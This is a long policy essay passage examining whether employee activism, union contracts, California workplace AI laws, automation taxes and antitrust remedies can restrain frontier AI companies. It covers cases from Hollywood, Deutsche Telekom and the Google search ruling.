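| Microsoft employees protested against the Israeli military's use of its technology (2024–25) | Microsoft dismissed several protesters, then cut off some services to one intelligence unit after *The Guardian* reported mass surveillance |

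Staff did best when the company had little money at stake, or when a newspaper was making the same complaint. Project Maven was worth only a few million dollars to Google at first, and OpenAI's exit agreements earned it nothing. Nimbus, by contrast, was worth $1.2 billion to Google and Amazon together. Google's employees also had more power in 2018, when technology companies were competing to hire almost any good engineer. By 2024 the same companies had laid off tens of thousands of people.

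Even the success over Maven was partial. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and Google kept its promise about weapons for less than seven years. Protests across several companies could in theory stop the Pentagon from switching contractors. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees tried this in February 2026 by signing a letter that supported Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon almost at once, though it soon added clearer limits on surveillance after heavy criticism.

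A union would make such protests more lasting. By April 2025 about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were trying to join the Communication Workers Union, largely because of the company's military work. British law lets a union with enough support force an employer to negotiate, but only over pay, hours and holidays. The staff could use a union to organise and to protect people who speak out, but they couldn't legally compel Google to bargain over who may buy its models.

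### Employees who own shares

There is reason to doubt that technical staff will ever restrain their employers very much, because employees who own shares gain from faster growth. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. OpenAI's employees had made their preference fairly clear in 2023, when they threatened to follow Altman out of the company.

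Suppose an engineer holds $5 million of shares, and delaying a model by six months would cut the share price by a tenth. Supporting the delay would cost the engineer $500,000. If the delay makes a disaster slightly less likely, everybody benefits, and the engineer gets only a tiny part of that benefit. Liability law tries to correct this problem for companies, but nothing corrects it for employees.

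People don't always follow their financial interests. Kokotajlo was ready to lose most of what his family owned, and an engineer who has already sold a few million dollars of shares can afford to resign. Many people joined frontier developers because they took the dangers seriously. But the employees most troubled by a company's conduct are also the most likely to leave, and they then lose their access to information and their influence over colleagues. OpenAI's critics now include many of its former safety researchers.

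Share ownership might matter less if companies paid safety staff in, for example, cash or shares that they could not sell for ten years. A quick release would then at least not make them rich. But developers also want models that can do AI research, and if they succeed, a few hundred engineers who threaten to resign will have about as little leverage as Sama's labellers have now, however they are paid.

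## Can workers limit AI companies through rules on workplace use?

Frontier developers earn much of their money from employers who want their staff to produce more, or who want fewer staff. These employers' workers almost never bargain with the developer, but they can bargain with their employer and vote. If a contract or a law stops a hospital from letting software make clinical decisions, the hospital has less reason to buy software that makes them.

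Kilic wrote in *We Need a Worker-Centric Approach to AI Policy* that the 2023 Hollywood strikes showed that collective bargaining can shape how AI develops. Contracts have changed how some employers use AI, but there is much less evidence that they have changed what developers build.

### How a workplace rule reaches a developer

Suppose a company employs 100 call-centre workers at $50,000 a year each. A developer could sell it an assistant that suggests answers during calls. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that such a tool helped customer-support staff resolve about 15% more problems per hour, so the assistant might be worth $750,000 a year to the company. An agent that replaced all 100 workers would be worth up to $5 million a year. The developer can charge far more for the agent, so it has good reason to direct its research towards replacing workers.

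If a law entitled callers to speak to a person, and the company had to keep 40 workers to comply, the agent would be worth at most $3 million. That is still four times as much as the assistant, and the law would have to preserve 85 of the 100 jobs before the two products were worth the same. A single rule therefore reduces the profit from replacing workers, but usually doesn't eliminate it.

California enacted a law like this in September 2026. AB 1609 requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). But a rule in one state affects only part of a developer's market. Developers also sell a lot of AI to software companies, and very few programmers belong to unions.

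### What Hollywood's writers won

The Writers Guild of America went on strike in May 2023, mostly over pay. It also wanted the studios to agree that AI could not write or rewrite scripts, that AI text could not serve as source material, and that nobody could train AI on its members' work, as Techdirt's *The Writers' Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not* (2023) reported. The studios first offered annual meetings to discuss technology, according to the National Law Review's *Automating Entertainment* (2023). After 148 days they agreed to these terms:

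- AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material".
- A studio must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI, Fortune (2023) reported.
- Writers may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio cannot make them use it, according to LAist.
- AI text does not count as assigned material when the studio works out a writer's pay, or as source material when it works out the credits.

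The last of these terms protects pay the most. Writers earn less for a rewrite than for a new script. Without this term, a studio could generate a poor draft in a few minutes and hire a writer to fix it at the lower rate. Writers Guild of America East's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that a studio can no longer pay the lower rate for this work. Studios can still generate drafts, but they lose most of the saving.

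The writers did not get the ban on AI training they wanted. Their guild only reserved the right to argue that its contract or the law already prohibited such training. About a year later the studio Lionsgate agreed to let Runway, an AI video company, train a model on its film library.

The 2026 contract changed little. According to the Writers Guild of America's summary, it keeps the 2023 terms and adds that a studio must notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, but the summary mentions no right to be paid or to refuse. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary fairly light on AI.

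The guild's health fund was a more urgent problem than AI. Studios were making fewer shows and the fund was running short of money, so the guild's negotiators concentrated on it and won at least $321 million in additional contributions. Members approved the deal by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the Writers Guild of America's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement With AMPTP* (2026). A union has limited bargaining power, so using it to secure health insurance leaves less for negotiating over AI.

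### What the actors won

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck from July to November 2023 and won a requirement that producers get an actor's informed consent, and pay, for a digital replica (a computer-generated copy of the actor). Producers also need consent if they prompt an AI system with an actor's name and features and the resulting face has that actor's recognisable eyes, ears, nose or mouth.

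That left open the possibility of a face that resembled no particular person. Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress, made this seem much less hypothetical. Under the 2026 agreement, a synthetic performer must bring "significant additional value" to the film, according to Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026). TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the producer would have to prove that value. Arbitrators will probably have to decide how much is significant.

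*Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the votes were in favour, though only about 19% of eligible members voted. The actors got the contract without another strike, perhaps because the studios wanted to avoid a repeat of the last one.

Consent rules may have influenced developers' products. Disney's December 2025 agreement to license its characters to OpenAI's video generator, Sora, excluded actors' faces and voices. But actors also have legal rights over their likenesses, so Disney might have insisted on this exclusion even without a union contract.

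### Contracts in other trades

Unions in other industries have also negotiated over AI. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* collects many of their contracts. One of its two authors directs research for the Communications Workers of America, which negotiated several of the contracts.

| Workers | What their contract does |
|---|---|
| UPS delivery staff | Bars new technology that would eliminate significant parts of the workforce, including drones and driverless vehicles, until 2028 |
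| 40,000 hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas | Provides advance notice, training, severance pay, privacy rights and wider bargaining rights |
| Journalists at some news organisations | Lets only journalists use generative AI, and prohibits job cuts driven by AI |
| Telephone company staff | Says that employers should use monitoring mainly for training, and protects staff who miss some time targets |
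| Film and theatre crews | Sets up a committee on AI training and stops employers from outsourcing AI work to non-union labour |

The UPS contract comes closest to reducing demand for a developer's product, since it keeps a large buyer out of the market for several years. The Las Vegas contract mostly makes automation slower and more expensive. Other agreements change who controls the automation but not how much of it there is. For example, hotel housekeepers who had to follow an app's cleaning order analysed its data and won back the right to choose the order themselves. This matters a lot to workers who push heavy carts between floors, but the hotel still pays for the app.

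### Works councils in Germany

American unions generally have to win each of these rights through bargaining. German law gives some of them to works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a company. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021 the employer has also had to pay for an outside expert when the council needs to assess an AI system.

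These rights have limits. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a manufacturer from letting its staff use ChatGPT. The court held that the works council had no veto because staff used their own accounts and the employer could not see what they typed.

Deutsche Telekom is the most complete example of how works councils deal with AI. According to Equitable Growth, its managers must consult the works council before buying new technology, and they decide together whether to ban a tool or negotiate over its use. A joint committee checks AI systems against agreed ethical rules. Supervisors have restricted access to individual performance data and must use it to help staff improve, not to discipline them.

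When Telekom introduced an AI assistant in its call centres, workers could choose whether to use it. Most did, and they helped correct its mistakes. Managers reported that fewer customers had to call back about the same problem. But this is only one company, and we can't know how it would have done without the agreements. Under a 2010 agreement, automation should first reduce subcontracting, which protected Telekom's own staff partly by exposing subcontractors' workers to job losses.

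Broader studies disagree about whether representation slows technology down:

- Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019), in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, compared German workplaces using a 2016 survey. Those with a works council had less digital technology on average, but councils seemed to encourage it where many employees did physically demanding work.
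- Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, used a survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representation were more likely to use robots. Companies that can afford robots may simply be more likely to have representatives.
- Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, had a better way to separate cause from coincidence. Germany stopped requiring worker-elected directors at certain companies founded after August 1994, so the economists could compare companies founded just before and just after that date. Companies with worker directors invested more in capital, if anything. But a seat on the board is a different right from a works council's veto.

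Councils therefore seem to influence which technology a company buys and how managers use it more than how much it buys. That helps workers but puts little pressure on AI developers. Call-centre staff, for example, may well use an assistant more if they trust it.

### California's "No Robo Bosses" law

Most workers have neither a union nor a works council, so unions have turned to legislation. In 2025, California's legislature passed the first "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools, according to the National Law Review.

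Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, tried again with SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer that relies mainly on an automated system to dismiss someone must have a human corroborate the decision. It must tell the employee that it did so, and the employee can ask for a description of the data used. The employer can't use the system's output if the reviewer finds it inaccurate or misleading.

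The reviewer may confirm the output using the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a picker because a faulty scanner recorded her as idle. A manager could check the scanner's records, see that they show her as idle, and approve the dismissal. A conscientious manager would ask her about it, but the law doesn't require that.

The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes two hours of a manager's time at $50 an hour, it costs $100, so the penalty alone deters only employers who expect to get caught at least a fifth of the time. A court can add damages, including punitive damages, but only the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can bring the case. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier draft let workers sue for themselves. Legislators also removed almost every mention of "deactivation",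 the usual term for cutting off a gig worker's account. The European Union's directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, does cover gig workers and requires a human to decide whether to cut off their accounts.

Even so, the law usefully shifts the burden of proof to employers. Once the state shows that an employer used an automated system in disciplining someone, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not mainly rely on the system.

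### The rest of the unions' programme

*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that SB 947 was one of nine AI bills on which unions had told Newsom their support for any presidential campaign would depend. He signed seven of them. One bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions. Johnson quotes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health care company Kaiser and whose hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. Another bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, and a third keeps licensed professionals in charge of clinical decisions. Earlier that month, Newsom had signed laws that stop the state's public schools and the California State University from replacing teaching staff with AI.

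California's governor vetoed a bill to protect nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI. He also vetoed one that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). Of these bills, the notice bill came closest to the German system and was probably the most useful for influencing what employers buy.

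Employers had opposed much of the package. The California Farm Bureau's *Automated Decision-Making System, Tech Displacement Notification Bills Clear Senate* (2026) objected to the cost of complying with SB 947 and the risk of being sued under it. The final text seems to have addressed at least some of that concern, since its penalty is modest and it does not allow private lawsuits.

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, adopted a national programme in October 2025 that calls for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, training, copyright protection, and a place for workers in AI research and development. It had made a small start on the last of these in December 2023, when Microsoft agreed to let union members advise its AI developers. Microsoft also agreed to stay neutral if some groups of its workers tried to organise. An advisory role is much weaker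 than a veto, but hardly any other union has secured one from an AI company.

### Who reports that AI took a job?

Another of the new California laws, SB 951, adds to the 60 days' notice that employers already had to give of a mass layoff. They must also say whether AI or other automation substantially caused it, which jobs it affected and what kind of system will do the work, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The state will publish summaries every quarter. The rule applies to workplaces with at least 75 employees, usually when 50 or more lose their jobs within 30 days. As first proposed, the bill would have given workers 90 days' notice when technology displaced them and the first chance at other jobs in the company, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, but the final version does neither.

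In March 2025 New York added a box to its layoff forms for employers to tick if automation was a reason. In the first months, none of the hundreds of companies that filed notices ticked it. Employers seem readier to mention AI elsewhere. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks layoff announcements, found that employers attributed about 55,000 of 1.2 million American job cuts in 2025 to AI. A company may prefer to tell investors that it is automating when the real problem is weak sales, while disclosing nothing to the state. California asks for more detail than New York, but it also relies on what employers report.

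Senator Hawley and Democratic Senator Mark Warner proposed a national version in November 2025. Large companies would have to report quarterly on layoffs due to AI and on jobs they had decided not to fill because of it.

### Is AI reducing employment?

Unfilled jobs matter because the best evidence of harm so far concerns hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records covering millions of workers. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline. The study compared workers within the same company, so a company's general troubles can't explain the result. But it could partly reflect something else that hit junior programmers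 in particular, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

Lichtinger and Hosseini reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). They counted companies as adopters if they had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into their business, and compared them with companies that had not. Junior employment fell at the adopters, mainly because they hired fewer juniors. But companies choose whether to adopt AI, and the adopters may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

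Humlum and Vestergaard found in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to government records. Workers who used chatbots, and workplaces that encouraged their use, did no better or worse than others, and the data rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

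These findings are compatible because the Danish study averages over people who mostly had jobs already, while the American studies found a change among people seeking their first job. *Labor market impacts of AI*, a March 2026 paper by the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory, reported no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers, but tentative signs of slower hiring among the young. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but its result is consistent with the other studies.

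The case for workplace rules rests on modest measured harm and the fear of much greater harm. The studies mostly describe the effects of chatbots, and employers can now buy agents that finish a day's work alone. The Danish pay records end before those agents arrived, so I don't find them very reassuring. But if the harm continues to fall on people who are never hired, layoff notices and contracts that protect existing staff won't address most of it. An employer that can't dismiss anyone may also respond by recruiting even less.

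### Acemoglu's argument about taxes and research

The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks the government is partly to blame for how much companies automate. He is most worried about "so-so automation", which *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) describes as replacing workers with only limited gains in productivity. A self-service checkout, for example, saves the shop a wage, but the customer does the scanning. Companies would have less reason to adopt such technology if they paid the same tax on machines and people.

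Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the effective US tax rate on labour was more than 25%, while the rate on equipment and software was about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. Workers and employers pay income and payroll taxes on wages, whereas companies can deduct the cost of equipment quickly. In 2025 Congress made full, immediate deduction permanent for most equipment.

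Suppose a worker and a machine each cost $50,000 a year before tax and do the same job equally well. The table shows what an employer pays for each if the tax is 25% on the worker and 5% on the machine, and if it is 15% on both.

| | 25% on workers, 5% on machines | 15% on both |
|---|---|---|
| Worker costing $50,000 | $62,500 | $57,500 |
| Machine costing $50,000 | $52,500 | $57,500 |
| Machine costing $58,000 | $60,900 | $66,700 |
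| Machine costing $10,000 | $10,500 | $11,500 |

With unequal rates, the employer saves $10,000 by choosing a machine that is no better than the worker. It would even buy the $58,000 machine, which uses $8,000 more of society's resources to do the same job. With equal rates, the employer has no financial incentive to choose either machine over the worker.

Taxing labor and machines equally would prevent wasteful automation, but not the highly effective automation that frightens people most. If an agent can do a $50,000 job for a few thousand dollars, no plausible change in tax rates will save the job. This is the main weakness of the argument for equal taxation as applied to AI.

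Acemoglu makes a similar argument about research. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), he and Restrepo wrote that the American government had retreated from funding and guiding innovation, leaving the direction of research to a few large companies whose business models favour automation. Tax relief for research doesn't correct this, because a company gets the same relief for trying to replace a nurse as for trying to help one. Acemoglu wants public money to go specifically to tools that help workers do more. A government could do this without taxing or banning anything, but officials would have to guess in advance which tools would help workers, even though the same model can help one accountant and replace another.

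### Proposals to tax automation

Some politicians want to go beyond equal rates. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with machines. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had suggested a "token tax" in May 2025 that might give the government about 3% of the revenue each time a customer paid to use a model. A tax that also funds public ownership of AI companies would raise different questions about economic power.

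A robot tax requires somebody to decide which machines replace workers, and companies would dispute those decisions. A token tax is easier to collect because developers already bill customers for use, but it taxes AI that assists a doctor at the same rate as AI that replaces one. A 3% token tax would raise money without slowing adoption much. Economists who have estimated the best rate don't support a very high one. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) puts the efficient tax on robots at between 1% and 3.7%, although it uses data on industrial robots, which do much less than current AI.

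California has tried a subsidy for employing people instead. According to Merchant, Newsom signed a law in the same week as SB 947 that gives local news organisations a tax credit of $20,000 for each of their first five full-time reporters and $15,000 for each additional one. A publisher that replaces a reporter with AI loses the credit. Matt Pearce of Rebuild Local News, which campaigned for the law, told Merchant that it "literally changes the math of automation." For each of the first five reporters, the credit would cover a third of a $60,000 salary. But a $20,000 credit for each of America's roughly 160 million workers would cost $3.2 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government collects, so this approach can work only for jobs that the public particularly wants to keep.

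### Few members and long contracts

About one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and only about 6% of private-sector workers do. Hollywood is also unusual because studios need particular writers and actors, and one union represents nearly all of them. An insurance company that wants to automate its claims department faces neither constraint.

Legislation partly answers this objection. SB 947 covers millions of people who have never joined a union, and it passed in large part because unions lobbied for it. The law is weaker than a good contract, though, and a union agreement can waive it if the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way.

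Bargaining is also slow. The writers' 2023 contract took a five-month strike and then fixed the terms until May 2026. Their new one lasts until May 2030. Nobody can say what models will be able to do with scripts by then, and the guild has limited means of renegotiating the terms sooner. Deutsche Telekom's arrangement handles new technology better because managers have to consult the council about each new tool. American unions have created some technology committees, and nurses have used theirs to press hospitals on AI, but most committees can only advise.

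### Do workplace rules make catastrophes less likely?

Workplace rules do little to prevent catastrophic accidents directly. A Hollywood contract or works council would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because no employer had yet bought the model involved. The greatest danger may come from a developer using its models to automate its own research, which it can do without displacing any union members. Rules that keep humans in charge of clinical decisions could prevent some deaths, but only in the hospitals they cover.

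Defenders of this approach reply that fear of job losses can build the largest coalition for regulating AI, which could then demand safety rules too. Events in California support the first claim. Governor Newsom vetoed several union-backed AI bills in 2025 but signed most of the 2026 ones after unions used his presidential hopes as leverage, putting pressure on him that no group of AI safety researchers could have matched.

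In 2024, SAG-AFTRA urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, the AI safety bill, although its members had no special stake in preventing cyberattacks or engineered viruses. Newsom vetoed it. It isn't clear that unions would give up anything of their own for a safety law, and they don't all want the industry to slow down. Construction unions have backed new data centres because their members get paid to build them.

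## Do these remedies leave the companies' economic power intact?

The remedies described so far can make an AI company more careful or raise its costs, but few of them change what it owns. Anthropic's settlement with authors cost a tiny fraction of what the company is now worth, and OpenAI agreed to buy more of Microsoft's cloud services at the same time as it made concessions to the attorneys general.

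Some critics think the companies' economic power is the main problem. The AI Now Institute makes this case most fully, in reports from 2023 and 2025. In the second and longer report, *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) write that people should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is useful. Karen Hao makes a similar criticism when she describes AI companies as empires, but AI Now focuses on markets and proposes many more laws.

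### How one advantage produces another

The AI Now Institute's main argument in its 2023 report was that "there is no AI without Big Tech", by which it meant Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. These companies had the most data about people's behaviour and, in several cases, the computers needed to train large models. Governments had also begun to treat them as national assets in a contest with China, which made officials reluctant to restrain them.

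The 2025 report adds capital and distribution, meaning the ways a product reaches its users. Google has all of these advantages. It owns data centres and designs its own chips, so it can train Gemini without renting computers. It can put Gemini in front of everyone who uses its search engine. Those users bring in more data and advertising revenue, which pays for more data centres. A start-up with an equally good model has to rent computers, perhaps from Google, and persuade people to try an unfamiliar website.

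Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, can also invest on better terms than other investors. Suppose one of them puts $10 billion into a developer, which spends it all on the investor's cloud. If the computing power costs $6 billion to provide, the cloud company has bought $10 billion of shares for $6 billion. The discount is smaller if other customers would have rented the same computers. In early 2025 Microsoft also had a right to 20% of OpenAI's revenue, according to *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of the AI Now Institute's 2025 report.

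That chapter argues that cloud owners benefit whether computing power is scarce or cheap, because they control the supply when it is scarce, and people use models more when the models become more efficient. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model in January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost 17% of its value in a day, but shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose.

The argument has held up well for data centres. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon expected to spend about $300 billion on them in 2025. Tom's Hardware put the companies' total capital spending that year at about $410 billion, and in October 2026 Fortune reported plans totalling up to $740 billion for 2026.

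The argument about concentration has held up less well for models. The 2023 report called AI start-ups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" that were competing to be bought. Brennan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI had no profitable uses and that none were "even on the horizon." Anthropic has since become one of the world's most valuable companies without being bought, although Amazon and Google own part of it. American companies, including Airbnb, also use cheap Chinese models that anybody can download, according to a congressional report that The Record covered in November 2026. Developers now compete hard to sell models, but most still depend on a few companies for computers. A law that creates more model developers would therefore address the less concentrated part of the industry.

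### The remedies AI Now distrusts

In its 2023 report, AI Now argued that audits should no longer be the main policy response to harmful AI. It objected that audits leave outsiders to find the harm and that there was no agreed way to conduct them. It also thought companies supported mild rules to head off strict ones. For example, Microsoft backed a facial recognition law in Washington state that required audits, while many campaigners wanted to ban police from using the technology.

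The AI Now Institute is equally sceptical of promises. In 2023, AI companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden. A year later, according to *A Roadmap for Action*, the last chapter of the institute's 2025 report, the companies reported doing more testing but could not show that it had reduced any risk.

AI Now would instead make companies prove that their products are safe before selling them, as drugmakers must. It would ban some uses, such as using AI to deny health insurance claims or using surveillance data to set a person's wages. It would also bar companies that repeatedly break the law from selling AI to the government. Enforcement agencies would need technical staff. In January 2025, only two federal agencies were known to have such staff, and the Trump administration then cut both teams.

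Rejecting audits altogether would go too far. An independent auditor might have found the flaws in OpenAI's test environment before the attack on Hugging Face, while a ban on surveillance wages would not have helped. The 2025 chapter calls for independent testing, so the institute's complaint is that legislators pass an audit law and then do nothing more.

In the roadmap's section on labour, Andrea Dehlendorf wants unions to use their power over employers to influence the whole industry. In Pennsylvania, a public employees' union negotiated a board of workers to oversee the state government's use of generative AI. Nurses at Kaiser stopped it from introducing software that underestimated how sick patients were. Both efforts restrain AI companies' customers, and Dehlendorf acknowledges that nobody has seriously tried to organise the technology sector itself on a large scale.

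### Could the law make companies loyal to their users?

Legal scholars had a similar argument about social media before ChatGPT existed. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed that companies such as Facebook and Google should be "information fiduciaries." A fiduciary must act in another person's interest. Patients tell doctors private things because they need help and can't judge the doctor's work, so the law requires doctors to be careful, discreet and loyal. Balkin argued that people depend on digital companies in much the same way. He also thought the idea would survive a First Amendment challenge, because American courts already let states limit what professionals do with their clients' secrets.

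The proposal quickly became popular. A group of Democratic senators based a bill on it in December 2018, and Mark Zuckerberg appeared to endorse it a couple of months later, according to the Open Markets Institute's *"Information Fiduciaries" Idea Won't Fix Platform Monopolies*. The institute, which campaigns against monopolies, did not see Zuckerberg's support as a good sign.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and David Pozen of Columbia Law School made two main objections. The first was that directors' duties to users would conflict with their duties to shareholders. Facebook's directors owe loyalty to shareholders, who profit when users spend more time on the site and reveal more about themselves. A doctor, by contrast, does not normally earn a living by selling advertisers access to patients. Directors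 who owed loyalty to both users and shareholders would have to betray one group, and Khan and Pozen expected it to be the users.

Their second objection was political. They feared the proposal would encourage an "enervating complacency" about the platforms' structural power. Facebook would still own Instagram and WhatsApp even if it were legally required to be loyal, and legislators who had imposed that requirement might think no further action was needed.

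Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors have no duty to make money by breaking the law. If a statute requires a company to be loyal to its users, its directors serve the shareholders within that limit, just as they do under pollution laws. He also argued that governments could both impose fiduciary duties and enforce competition law. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2020), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, addressed the claim that his model was incompatible with Delaware law.

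Balkin's legal argument is stronger. Banks and investment advisers have shareholders and still owe fiduciary duties to some of their clients. The conflict with duties to shareholders is even weaker at OpenAI and Anthropic, because the directors of a public benefit corporation must already consider people other than shareholders. But Khan and Pozen were right that a duty of loyalty would work against the companies' incentives every day, so somebody would have to enforce it constantly.

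They were also right that a duty of loyalty has limited reach, since it would not affect who owns the data centres. It could still stop a chatbot from recommending a worse mattress because the mattress's maker had paid. That would be well worth having, because people tell chatbots things they would never post on Facebook, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

### Blocking mergers, and deals that avoid the name

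The most familiar structural remedy is to stop a company from buying its competitors or suppliers. The FTC sued in 2021 to prevent Nvidia from buying Arm, which designs chips that many of Nvidia's competitors rely on. Nvidia dropped the deal, and Arm has done well as an independent company.

AI companies have since found ways to get most of the benefits of a merger without merging. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had built its own chatbot, and reportedly paid it about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Inflection still existed, but Microsoft had its founders and its technology. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the deal counted as a merger but allowed it because Inflection had been a weak competitor. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI a few months later.

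AI Now wants regulators to review such deals in advance or restrict them. It also wants to ban people from sitting on the boards of both a large technology company and an AI start-up.

Regulators have done little about Microsoft's tie to OpenAI. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI. Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had held considerable influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had never gained control, so there was no merger to review. A January 2025 study by FTC staff described ways such partnerships could harm competition but did not require companies to change them.

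OpenAI's need for computing power loosened its ties to Microsoft more than any regulator did. Under the October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft received about 27% of the new company and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Days later OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of cloud services from Amazon, which made it less dependent on Microsoft but more dependent on another of the few large cloud providers.

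Cutting such ties can also hurt the smaller company. In 2024, the Department of Justice proposed that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a sale would harm it and help larger competitors, and the department dropped the proposal in March 2025.

### Separating cloud businesses from model developers

A cloud company that also sells models has a reason to favour its own models. It can give its researchers the newest chips first and learn from a competitor's bills how fast that competitor is growing. *A Roadmap for Action* would bar cloud companies from the market for general-purpose models and make Big Tech companies spin off their cloud businesses. It would also stop chip designers from investing in AI developers, which would rule out many of Nvidia's deals.

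Congress set a precedent in 1906 when it prohibited railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because a railway that owned a coal mine could overcharge rival mines for transport or leave their coal waiting.

A separation rule would be simple to enforce because officials wouldn't have to decide whether each price was fair, but introducing it would be very disruptive. Google would have to part with either its cloud business or Google DeepMind, whose researchers work closely with the people who design its chips. An independent DeepMind would lose the search advertising money that pays for long research projects, and its new investors might press it to release products sooner. No major government has adopted such a rule for AI, and the most prominent attempt to break up a technology company has failed in part.

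### What the Google search case did about AI

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. The government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and OpenAI told the court it would be interested in buying Chrome. Brennan and colleagues took that interest as evidence that even the best-known AI start-up could not reach enough people without Big Tech's infrastructure.

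Mehta refused in September 2025 to order a sale because he thought chatbots had begun to compete seriously with Google, making drastic measures less necessary. But he prohibited exclusive distribution contracts for Google's search engine, Chrome and the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which could include AI companies. Google may still pay to have its products installed under non-exclusive contracts. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

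The AI Now Institute said the ruling "Gets it Wrong on Generative AI," complaining that the judge had relied on AI as a source of new competition without properly examining who controlled the AI market. Apple's decision in January 2026 to base a new version of Siri on Gemini gives this complaint some support, because Google, which already supplied the iPhone's usual search engine, now supplies much of its AI too. Still, the ruling on Gemini was useful because it stopped Google from repeating in chatbots the contracts that had protected it in search, before the chatbot market had settled.

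Other attempts to break up companies have also disappointed their supporters. The FTC tried to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, but a federal judge ruled against the agency in November 2025.

### Serving every customer on equal terms

Governments could regulate the companies more like utilities without breaking them up. An electricity company usually has to supply everyone in its area at published prices, and if it opens a bakery, it can't cut off power to competing bakeries. AI Now proposes similar rules for cloud services and AI models. A cloud company could not give its own models better terms, use its customers' data to compete with them, or punish them for building a competing product.

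Companies have already used their control over data and AI models against customers who compete with them or might join a competitor. In 2023 Microsoft threatened to restrict customers' access to its Bing search data if they used it to develop competing chatbots. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the access of Windsurf, a coding start-up, to its Claude models after reports that OpenAI would buy the company. Anthropic understandably didn't want to supply its main competitor, but Windsurf's customers lost a service they were using.

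Europe has gone further than America. A law that has applied since September 2025 makes it easier for customers to switch cloud companies, and from January 2027 it will ban switching charges. In November 2025 the European Commission began examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should face the EU's rules for digital "gatekeepers". A month later Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have excluded other companies' chatbots from WhatsApp.

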